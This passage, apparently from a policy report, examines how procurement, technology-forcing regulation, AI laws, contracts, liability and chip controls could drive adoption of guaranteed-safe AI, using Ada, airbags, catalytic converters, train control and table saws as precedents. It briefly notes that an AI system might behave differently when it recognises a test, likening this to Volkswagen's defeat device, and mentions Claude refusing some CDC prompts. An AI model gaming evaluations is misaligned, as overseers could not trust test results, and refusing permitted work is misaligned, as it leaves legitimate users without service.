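Keller (2000), in *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, reports that about a year later the department closed its Ada office and cut off nearly all funding. By then the department had dropped both the mandate and the support that was supposed to make Ada attractive without one.

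### Where Ada survived

Ada remained in use after the mandate ended. By 2000, programmers were using tools from the Ada supplier Green Hills for the Joint Strike Fighter and for upgrades to the B-1B and B-52 bombers. Another supplier, DDC-I, provided tools for an army helicopter and had seen Ada used in yachts and video systems. Before the mandate ended, companies had adopted Ada for some civilian uses with demands similar to military ones, including commercial aircraft, process control and medical instruments. Boeing did not have to use Ada in its airliners, but planned to continue with it because a single language made it easier to build good tools.

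Several suppliers thought Ada did better without the mandate, because customers could judge it on its merits, but these suppliers had an interest in sounding optimistic. Green Hills reported that its Ada business was growing by 40 to 50 per cent a year. It also said that it was picking up work as competitors reduced their support, and that overall demand was not growing quickly.

The mandate had helped create this niche by leaving the department with 50 million lines of weapons code and contractors who knew how to maintain it. It had not achieved the original hope of making Ada a leading commercial language.

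### When a buyer can set the standard

How much influence a buyer has depends on its share of a seller's income and on what the seller would lose elsewhere by complying. Suppose a government provides a fraction s of an AI developer's income. If the developer changed its whole product to meet the government's requirement, it would lose a fraction l of its income from everyone else. Leaving other costs aside, the developer should make the change if

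s ≥ l(1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ l/(1 + l)

If the change would drive away 10 per cent of other business, the government has to provide at least 9.1 per cent of the developer's income. If it would drive away half, the government has to provide at least a third, and if it would drive away only 1 per cent, the government has to provide about 1 per cent.

The developer can also make a separate version for the government. Suppose the government provides 5 per cent of the developer's income, and changing the whole product would lose 10 per cent of the rest. The developer would then lose 9.5 per cent of its income to keep 5 per cent. It would do better to refuse the government's requirement, unless it could make a separate version for less than 5 per cent of its income. In that case, the government would get its safe system and everyone else would go on buying the ordinary one, much as happened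 with Ada.

A large safety penalty therefore makes it hard for a government to spread a safe design through purchasing alone. It may achieve more by requiring only that suppliers support the design. Dewar recalled an older rule under which the government bought only computers that supported COBOL, a language for business software. The rule ensured that COBOL was available whenever it was the best choice, without forcing anyone to use it. The National Research Council similarly wanted suppliers of computers for weapons to provide a good Ada compiler. A government could require AI developers to make their models work inside an independent gatekeeper. Developers would lose few other customers by doing so, even if most users never installed a gatekeeper.

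A government that required guaranteed-safe AI before it worked well could give it a bad reputation that lasted even after its faults were fixed. But if the government waited too long, businesses would already have built their tools and habits around mainstream systems.

A government would also need enough experts to judge exceptions, and evidence that the requirement was working. Its officials would have to assess world models and safety specifications, which is harder than checking which language a contractor used. Without that assessment, contractors could comply with proofs that guarantee almost nothing, like the verified programs with no `ensures` line.

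The comparison with Ada is too pessimistic for a safe AI that takes ordinary requests, since its users would have nothing new to learn. But a gatekeeper that needs formal specifications could face the same shortage of trained people that Ada did, because few people would train for jobs that only the government offered.

Government purchasing could still pay for a safe system's early development and keep its tools and experts available, but the government would remain exposed to unsafe AI that others use.

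## Adoption by law: rules that forced safer technology

A purchasing rule binds only a government's own suppliers, but a law can remove an unsafe product from a whole country's market. A *technology-forcing regulation* gives an industry a deadline to meet a standard that it cannot yet meet or does not want to meet. American rules of this kind put catalytic converters and airbags into cars and automatic brakes into trains, all later than planned. A similar proposal for table saws failed, although customers could already buy a saw that stopped when it touched a finger.

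### How a rule can force technology

The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent a year later. Engineers tested sample cars by running them through a fixed driving cycle on rollers and measuring the exhaust. A company that sold a car without approval from the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a fine of up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost.

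A fine works only if companies expect to pay it. Suppose compliance costs a carmaker C per car, the fine is F, and the company thinks the regulator will enforce the rule with probability q. Leaving other costs aside, the company should comply if

C ≤ qF

*Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) cites an EPA estimate that the 90 per cent cuts in emissions added $746 to the cost of a car. With a fine of $10,000 per car, a carmaker had reason to comply if it thought enforcement was at least 7.5 per cent likely.

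But the chance that the rule is enforced depends on what the other carmakers do. If one of them complies, the regulator can punish the rest and people can still buy cars. If none complies, enforcing the rule would shut down the industry, which few politicians would allow. Carmakers can therefore gain if they all fail to comply. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution control, and they settled the case without admitting it.

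The Clean Air Act is a *performance standard*, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. A *technology standard* specifies the device they must use. Lee and colleagues explain that a performance standard encourages companies to look for the cheapest solution, while a technology standard gives them little reason to improve on the specified device. The difference can disappear in practice, because regulators often base the required performance on a particular prototype.

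### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter is a chamber in the exhaust pipe, coated with metals such as platinum, that turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers had little commercial reason to fit one. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual customers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, and that the government therefore had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

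Carmakers fought the law. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". As Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the Art*, the law let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) lists five companies that asked for this, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. The EPA head granted the suspension but set interim limits, and most carmakers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models to meet them. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for the other carmakers to call those limits impossible.

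Any longer delay needed an act of Congress, which the carmakers also got. Congress moved the deadline for hydrocarbons to 1980 and the deadlines for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to 1981, so the standards took effect five or six years late. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

The law still worked. According to the EPA, new passenger vehicles emit 98 to 99 per cent less of most exhaust pollutants than those of the 1960s. Access Magazine reports that virtually every analysis finds that the benefits of emission and safety rules exceed their cost, even if that cost is $4,000 a car. Because the standard did not specify a device, regulators could tighten it as technology improved. Carmakers replaced the first converters with better ones around 1980 and added electronic controls that kept the right mix of air and fuel. *Environmental regulation and technological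 development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) traces the computerised car partly to this work, a result nobody had expected in 1970.

### Airbags

American safety regulators issued their airbag rule in the same year as the Clean Air Act, and it applied to the same companies. It required cars to protect front-seat occupants by July 1973, and all occupants a year later, without the occupants having to do anything. To pass the test, a car had to hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour without causing certain injuries to a dummy the size of an average man. The rule did not name airbags, but the transport secretary had publicly made clear that he meant them.

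The crash test caused the first delay. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that regulators could demand technology that did not yet exist, but it found the description of the crash-test dummy too vague. Two laboratories could follow it, build different dummies, and get different results from the same car.

Regulators then let carmakers postpone airbags by fitting an interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. General Motors ordered 100,000 sets of airbag sensors and offered airbags on some models from 1974 to 1976, but sold only 10,000 cars with them.

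After that, the rule changed with each administration. One transport secretary dropped it in 1976, his successor restored it in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. Insurers, which would have paid fewer claims if cars had airbags, sued. In its 1983 *State Farm* ruling, the Supreme Court wrote that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. It held that the regulators had acted arbitrarily by cancelling the rule without considering whether to require airbags alone.

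A new rule in 1984 phased in automatic protection, either airbags or automatic seat belts. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988. In 1991, Congress required them in all new cars from September 1997, 24 years after the first deadline. Safety regulators credit front airbags with saving about 50,000 American lives by 2017.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that catalytic converters arrived much sooner than airbags because of politics and the way regulators carried out the rules, not because of the devices' cost or complexity. The costs support their argument. In 1984 the transport department estimated that airbags for both front seats would cost about $320 a car, less than half the $746 for emission controls. The EPA also had far less power to delay its own standard than the safety regulators did.

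Lee and colleagues think this account neglects the technology and how carmakers and their suppliers developed it. They counted American patents from 1968 to 1998 and found 2,108 on emission control and 6,357 on safety. Patenting in both fields rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when regulation was strict, and fell in the 1980s. Airbag patents also rose after years in which safety equipment cost carmakers more, the study's measure of regulatory pressure. Other events in those years could also have contributed to the pattern. But if regulation did encourage the patents, then regulation can lead to inventions long before carmakers install them. A technically successful alignment moonshot would already have the invention, but adoption, the slow part, would still lie ahead.

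### Positive train control

*Positive train control* stops a train if its driver fails to. A computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives signals and speed limits by radio, and brakes if the train is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. American accident investigators had recommended something similar since a collision in 1969. In September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, missed a red signal while texting, and 25 people died. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and the president signed it 34 days after the crash. The law required the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

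The federal railway regulator had to carry out the law even though it estimated that doing so would cost about $13 billion over 20 years and prevent less than $0.7 billion in accident losses.

Some railways already had similar systems, but American trains often run on other companies' tracks, so the equipment had to work on every company's tracks. The railways also needed radio frequencies and thousands of new antennas. In 2015, with most of the work unfinished, they warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, or to 2020 for railways that met intermediate targets such as installing all the equipment. By the end of 2020, the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track that the law covered. Freight railways had spent more than $10 billion, a little over 1 per cent of their revenue in those years.

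Nobody can yet measure the benefit precisely. The accidents that the system prevents had killed about six people a year, so a change will take a long time to show up in the statistics. But inspectors can check that the equipment is running and brakes when it should.

### Finger-saving table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. SawStop's saws put a small electrical signal on the blade. A finger conducts electricity, so touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The user gets a small cut and has to buy a new brake cartridge for about $95, and usually a new blade.

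SawStop's inventors asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to regulate table saws in April 2003, and saws with their safety device went on sale the next year. The commission did not begin work on a rule until 2011. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), its second full proposal, set out a test in which a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. In the commission's own tests, SawStop's saws cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep.

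Manufacturers preferred a voluntary standard, which since 2010 had required better blade guards. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 people for blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. One study did find about seven times as much risk on saws without the new guards, but it covered only injuries in 2017, and owners of those saws may have been less careful. Users often took the guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts. Proposals to add finger detection to the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

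The commission estimated that table saws injured about 49,000 Americans a year badly enough to need medical treatment, costing society $3.97 billion. About 4,500 of them lost all or part of a finger. The commission expected the rule to bring a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This estimate seems too high, because the commission assumed the device would prevent 90 per cent of the harm but did not apply that figure in its final calculation. Applying it gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, still several times the rule's cost.

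For buyers, though, the price increase was large. The commission expected the price of the cheapest saws to rise from $129 to $400 or more, and thought total sales might fall by between 17 and 50 per cent.

The other problem was SawStop's patents. Bosch had launched a rival saw that pulled the blade below the table, but in January 2017 a trade commission banned its import for infringing two of SawStop's patents. In February 2024 SawStop pledged to make one important patent free to use once the rule took effect (*SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2024). Three months later it sued Felder, an Austrian company whose system the safety commission had named as a possible competitor. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) noted that the suit involved three other patents, out of more than 100 that SawStop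 owned, and accused SawStop of using the safety commission to gain a monopoly.

Feldman later became the commission's acting chairman. The commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future attempt would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026, CPSC (2026) listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. In fact, the proposal named no device and described three ways to meet the standard. But one of the three was under an import ban, and Felder offered another only on saws costing more than $25,000, so most manufacturers would probably have had to deal with SawStop for some years.

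American manufacturers can therefore still sell table saws without the device in 2026. A new proposal looks unlikely soon. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that after more than a year of cuts, former staff fear the commission is weaker than ever.

### What separated success from delay

| | Converters | Airbags | Train control | Table saws |
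|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 1975 | 1973 | 2015 | None took effect |
| Full compliance | 1981, with one limit relaxed | 1997 | 2020 | None |
| Cost compared with price or revenue | Roughly 5–8% | About 3% | A little over 1% | Over 100% for the cheapest saws |
| Who gained from the rule | Makers of catalysts | Airbag suppliers and insurers | Makers of signalling equipment | Mainly one patent holder |
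| Who could delay it | Congress, after the first year | The regulators | Congress | The regulators |
| Victims | Everyone in a smoggy city | People in thousands of separate crashes | 25 people in one crash | About 4,500 amputations a year, one at a time |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they rule out some simple explanations. Congress required train control even though its costs far exceeded its benefits, while the saw rule was not adopted despite benefits that outweighed its costs. A single crash that killed 25 people also had more political effect than the thousands of fingers lost to saws every year.

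Proof that the device worked was not enough either. SawStop had a better product in 2003 than any carmaker had in 1970. A competitor showing it could comply by its own method, as Honda did, helped much more, because the regulator could then enforce the standard without giving one company the market. Suppliers who stand to gain from a rule can help in the same way if there are several of them. Companies such as Corning and Engelhard competed to supply parts for converters, whereas a saw manufacturer would have needed a licence from a direct rival.

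The exhaust limits also burdened competitors more evenly than the saw rule would have. Every carmaker selling in the United States, including foreign ones, had to meet the same limits, so none lost customers to a cheaper, dirtier car. The saw rule would have hurt the makers of cheap saws most and cost SawStop almost nothing, because all its saws already had the device.

All four rules had a test that a laboratory could repeat, although the airbag rule was delayed because its crash-test dummy was at first too imprecise. The main difference between the two car rules was who could grant a delay. When regulators can postpone their own deadline, companies have a reason to spend money on lobbying instead of engineering. Congress can also grant delays, but it attached conditions when it gave the railways more time, and railways that wanted the full extension had to show that they had installed the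 equipment.

### Objections to forcing technology

People may take more risks once a product protects them, which would cancel some of the benefit. Woodworkers told CPSC that the device would give users a false sense of security. The commission replied that people still fear a spinning blade, but admitted that it could not predict how users would behave. By its figures, injuries without the device cost society about $3,500 over the life of a typical small saw, and its highest estimate of the rule's cost was $1,210 per saw. The device would therefore pay for itself if it prevented roughly 35 per cent of the harm. Carelessness would have to cancel more than half of the expected 90 per cent reduction in harm before the rule cost more than it saved.

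Customers may also avoid the safer product. The commission accepted that some people would keep an old saw or switch to another tool that might be more dangerous. This is harder to prevent than carelessness, and it becomes more common as the price rises.

A third worry is that regulators will lock an industry into one design, or into a design that suits only their test. Performance standards make this less likely, as the steady improvement of converters shows, but a test can still distort a product. The airbag test used a dummy the size of an average man, and early airbags inflated with enough force to protect him. The Mercatus Center (1998) reports that regulators had by then attributed 105 deaths to airbags. Thirteen of those killed were infants in rear-facing seats, whose heads were close to the bag. Regulators later changed the tests to allow gentler airbags and to include smaller dummies.

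The Clean Air Act deals well with the objection about patents by allowing a court to order a patent's owner to license it on reasonable terms if other companies need it to comply. The product safety commission had no such power and could only hope that three years' notice would give competitors time to invent something else.

### How far this carries over to AI

A successful moonshot would give legislators a working system and so make it harder for mainstream developers to say that a strict standard was impossible. But complying could cost them a much larger share of the product's value. Suppose a regulator can exclude a developer from the market, and the safe design would reduce the developer's income by a fraction l. The condition for compliance is then

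l ≤ q

A carmaker that would lose 7 per cent by complying would do so if it thought enforcement at least 7 per cent likely. If guarantees covered only a fifth of the work that customers pay AI to do, a developer would lose 80 per cent by complying, and would do so only if it thought enforcement at least 80 per cent likely. It would have good reason to expect Congress to give way, because Congress gave way to carmakers and railways whose costs were far smaller.

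A developer can also leave a country rather than comply with its law. If the country provides a fraction m of the developer's income, and the developer has to use the same design everywhere, the condition becomes l ≤ qm. Even if enforcement were certain, a country that provided 40 per cent of a developer's income could not make the developer give up more than 40 per cent. A separate safe version for that country would let the developer stay without changing its design elsewhere, but it would not protect the country from AIs used abroad. American exhaust limits cleaned the air over Los Angeles regardless of what people drove in Europe, whereas a dangerous AI built abroad could cause harm anywhere. Customs officers can stop a foreign saw at the border, but anyone can download an AI model whose developer has published its weights.

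Regulators have usually learned from accidents. The Chatsworth train crash led Congress to require positive train control, and deaths caused by airbags led to better airbag tests. If the first serious AI accident is unrecoverable, nobody will be able to learn from it. But smaller accidents might come first and prompt similar laws. A safe AI system would then have an advantage if it was already finished, because Congress acts quickly after a disaster and tends to require whatever is available.

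The hardest problem may be designing the test. An artificial finger can represent a real one, but no accepted test shows that a general AI system is safe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one task in a million, testers would need to run about three million tasks without such a failure, and the tasks would have to resemble real use. The system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and switched on the full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

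Legislators could instead require a quantitative guarantee, which AI statutes now in force do not. This would formally be a performance standard, but if only one moonshot could meet it, mainstream developers would argue that it created a monopoly, as the saw manufacturers did. Publishing the moonshot's software and patents for anyone to use would weaken that argument. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the guarantee rested on an accurate model of the world and an adequate safety specification. If the specification were a robot's speed limit, they could check this in much the same way as they check a train's brakes. An emulated person would have no such specification, so a law could at most require evidence that the copy was faithful.

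A law could also set its deadline in advance, for example three years after an independent laboratory confirms that some system meets the standard at a stated maximum cost. Developers would then know that a successful moonshot would change what they could sell, and they could start adapting before it was finished. But they would also have a reason to dispute the laboratory's results and to withhold the models and computing power the moonshot needed.

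## What present laws and government contracts could require of AI developers

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to assess catastrophic risks, disclose what they are doing about them and report serious incidents. None of the laws prescribes a safe design or sets a numerical limit on risk, so a developer can comply with all of them while selling a mainstream system.

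### Three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (That much computation takes 30,000 H100 GPUs about three months.) Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces the risk. A catastrophe here means one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law sets no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

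The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, including violations of its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York nearly adopted a much stronger law. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state could have asked a court to stop them, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements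 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

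Illinois adds a check on whether companies keep their promises. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers need a similar framework from January 2028 and must pay for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, but does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough. Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* compares the law to securities regulation, because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge the product.

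### The European timetable

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which supervises these developers, has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The EU kept that date when it delayed other parts of the Act, according to ComplexDiscovery. Regulators can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can also order it to withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses.

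The EU will apply stricter rules to AI in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. It postponed these rules in a regulation that, according to Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These are 16 and 12 months later than the original deadlines.

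The high-risk rules come closest to setting a numerical standard. Before selling a system, the provider must test it against "probabilistic thresholds" and judge the remaining risk acceptable. But the provider chooses the thresholds and, for most stand-alone systems, including those that control electricity grids, also carries out the official assessment.

| | EU rules for the largest models | California | New York | Illinois |
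|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Required design | None | None | None | None |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None | None | None |

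The American fines are too small to change how a company builds its models. Even a $3 million fine is only 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. A developer certain of paying that fine once would still prefer it to a safe design that cost 1 per cent of its revenue. The EU's power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat because it puts all of the model's European revenue at risk.

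### Turning disclosure into a design requirement

A legislature could build a technology-forcing rule largely from parts that these laws already contain. It would first set a limit on risk, for example by requiring each developer to show that its systems have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, as California defines the term. If ten developers only just met that limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade would be about 1 per cent. Aviation regulators already use limits of this kind, and expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

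The law would then have to accept a proof as evidence that a system meets the limit. The EU has a suitable procedure, in which authorities presume that a company complies with a rule if it follows an officially recognised technical standard. A standards body could specify how to build the world model, who approves the safety specification and which proof checkers are acceptable. The state laws only require developers to describe how they incorporate technical standards and best practices into their frameworks. If guaranteed-safe AI became a recognised practice, a developer might have to discuss it publicly but wouldn't have to use it.

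Finally, the regulator would refuse to let developers deploy a model without the proof. New York's law and, from 2027, Illinois's forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without having filed a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists names, addresses and owners, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Legislators could require a proof certificate in the same filing, but they would need to set a far larger fine.

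The effect of a ban on unapproved models would depend on how the law defined deployment and which models it covered. California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to outsiders, so a ban on deployment alone would let a company keep using an unapproved model internally. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered a developer's own use. It included smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, but the final version has no separate rule for distilled models.

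### What regulators still lack

Regulators have no agreed way to measure the risk. Any bound from a proof has to allow for errors in its world model:

chance of catastrophe ≤ chance according to the model + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose the proof puts the risk at one in a million, but experts think there is a one in 100 chance that the model it relies on leaves out something important. The total risk could then be about one in 100. To meet a limit of one in 10,000, the experts would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the model leaves out nothing important, and nobody knows how to establish that for a general AI system.

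A regulator could instead prescribe a standard world model and treat the result as a score, as exhaust limits rely on a fixed driving cycle. This would make developers' results comparable, but the law would no longer limit the actual risk.

Inspectors who can judge world models and specifications are also scarce, because few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models. The Illinois audits may train more inspectors, but mostly to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Money should be a smaller problem, because New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

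The existing regulators don't have the legal authority to set a limit on risk either. New York's new office can write rules to carry out the law and add reporting requirements, but the law does not mention a power to set such a limit. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it, so a tight state limit might not cover systems developers build for the military.

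A successful moonshot would help to answer Hochul's objection that "unreasonable risk" is vague. The term will stay vague as long as nobody can say how much risk a careful developer could avoid, and a working system with a stated bound on its risk would give legislators a number. But technology companies lobbied against the original bill, and they would probably oppose a strict numerical limit too.

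### Governments as customers

A government can ask for more in a contract than its legislature is willing to put into law, but public contracts are small compared with developers' revenue. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The following February, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement was worth an average of at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of that revenue. By the rule for purchasers given earlier, a customer of this size can make a developer change its whole product only if the change would lose the developer less than about 0.7 per cent of its other business.

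Before the dispute described below, the department's checks mainly concerned security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. The order also describes safeguards interfering with government work. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then arranged access better suited to the agency's work.

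### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-known conflict over AI safety terms, the government wanted fewer restrictions. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department AI procurement contract include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

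On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

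The government argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that restrictions on lawful operations create uncertainty once the military relies on the company's AI.

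Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

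On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

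On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

The contract alone gave the department little influence over Anthropic, but threatening the company's other business gave it much more. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Even $1 billion a year would be about 7 per cent of its revenue in February, ten times as much as the contract. A government could use the same kind of threat to demand a safer design, but Lin's ruling blocked the broadest part of that threat, the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

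Guaranteed-safe AI might settle part of such a dispute. If the department wrote the safety specification and ran the gatekeeper, no supplier could veto an operation, and a strong enough guarantee would answer the objection about reliability. But the gatekeeper might block a necessary operation, which is close to what the appeals court's majority feared. A guarantee could not settle the argument over surveillance, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do with AI that works.

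### Liability and insurance

Courts and insurers could pressure developers even if no legislature requires a guarantee. The New York and Illinois laws do not give victims a new right to sue, but ordinary liability law still applies. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and an affordable safe-by-design system could be that alternative. A jury reached a similar conclusion about table saws in 2010, when it awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw that had no finger detection, but manufacturers continued to sell saws without it.

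European law is also becoming stricter. A revised EU directive lets victims claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for only 5 per cent. Liability would give it no incentive to prevent the other 95 per cent, even if it expected every victim to sue successfully.

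In more ordinary uses, a guarantee could lower insurance premiums. Suppose a factory wants $1 billion of cover, and its AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that large. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be $10 million. If a guarantee reduced the chance to 0.01 per cent, the premium would fall to $100,000, so the factory should switch if the safe system cost less than $9.9 million a year extra. But the insurer would have to trust the world model without a long record of claims to check it against. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their policies.

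### Foreign rivals and the supply of chips

Applying strict rules to sales weakens the common objection that they would only move AI development elsewhere. New York's law covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in the state, and the EU's covers AI that companies sell in Europe, wherever they are based. A developer that moved its offices would still have to comply or give up those customers.

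The objection is stronger for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can run in any country without anyone's permission. If the safe system were much worse or more expensive, many potential customers could use a free model instead.

Supporters of strict rules reply that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest circuits. The 30,000 H100s that could reach California's threshold in three months would cost roughly $1 billion, so suppliers would notice the buyer.

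The United States already uses this control over supply. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to access chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

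The rule depends on who uses the chips, not on whether their AI is safe. To enforce a safe design, the government would have to set conditions on what the chips run. For example, a data centre might lose its licence if it trained a model above a certain size without an approved certificate, or if it refused to let inspectors check its records. The inspectors would need to recognise a training run without reading customers' private data. Other countries would have little reason to cooperate if the United States exempted its own developers.

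Chip controls are better at preventing training than use, because a published model needs few chips to run. China also makes some advanced chips of its own, and training is becoming more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years. Licences might therefore hold back unsafe rivals long enough for developers to finish a safe system that was nearly ready, but probably not one that was a decade away.

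## Verified AI in critical infrastructure, and what a demonstration there can change

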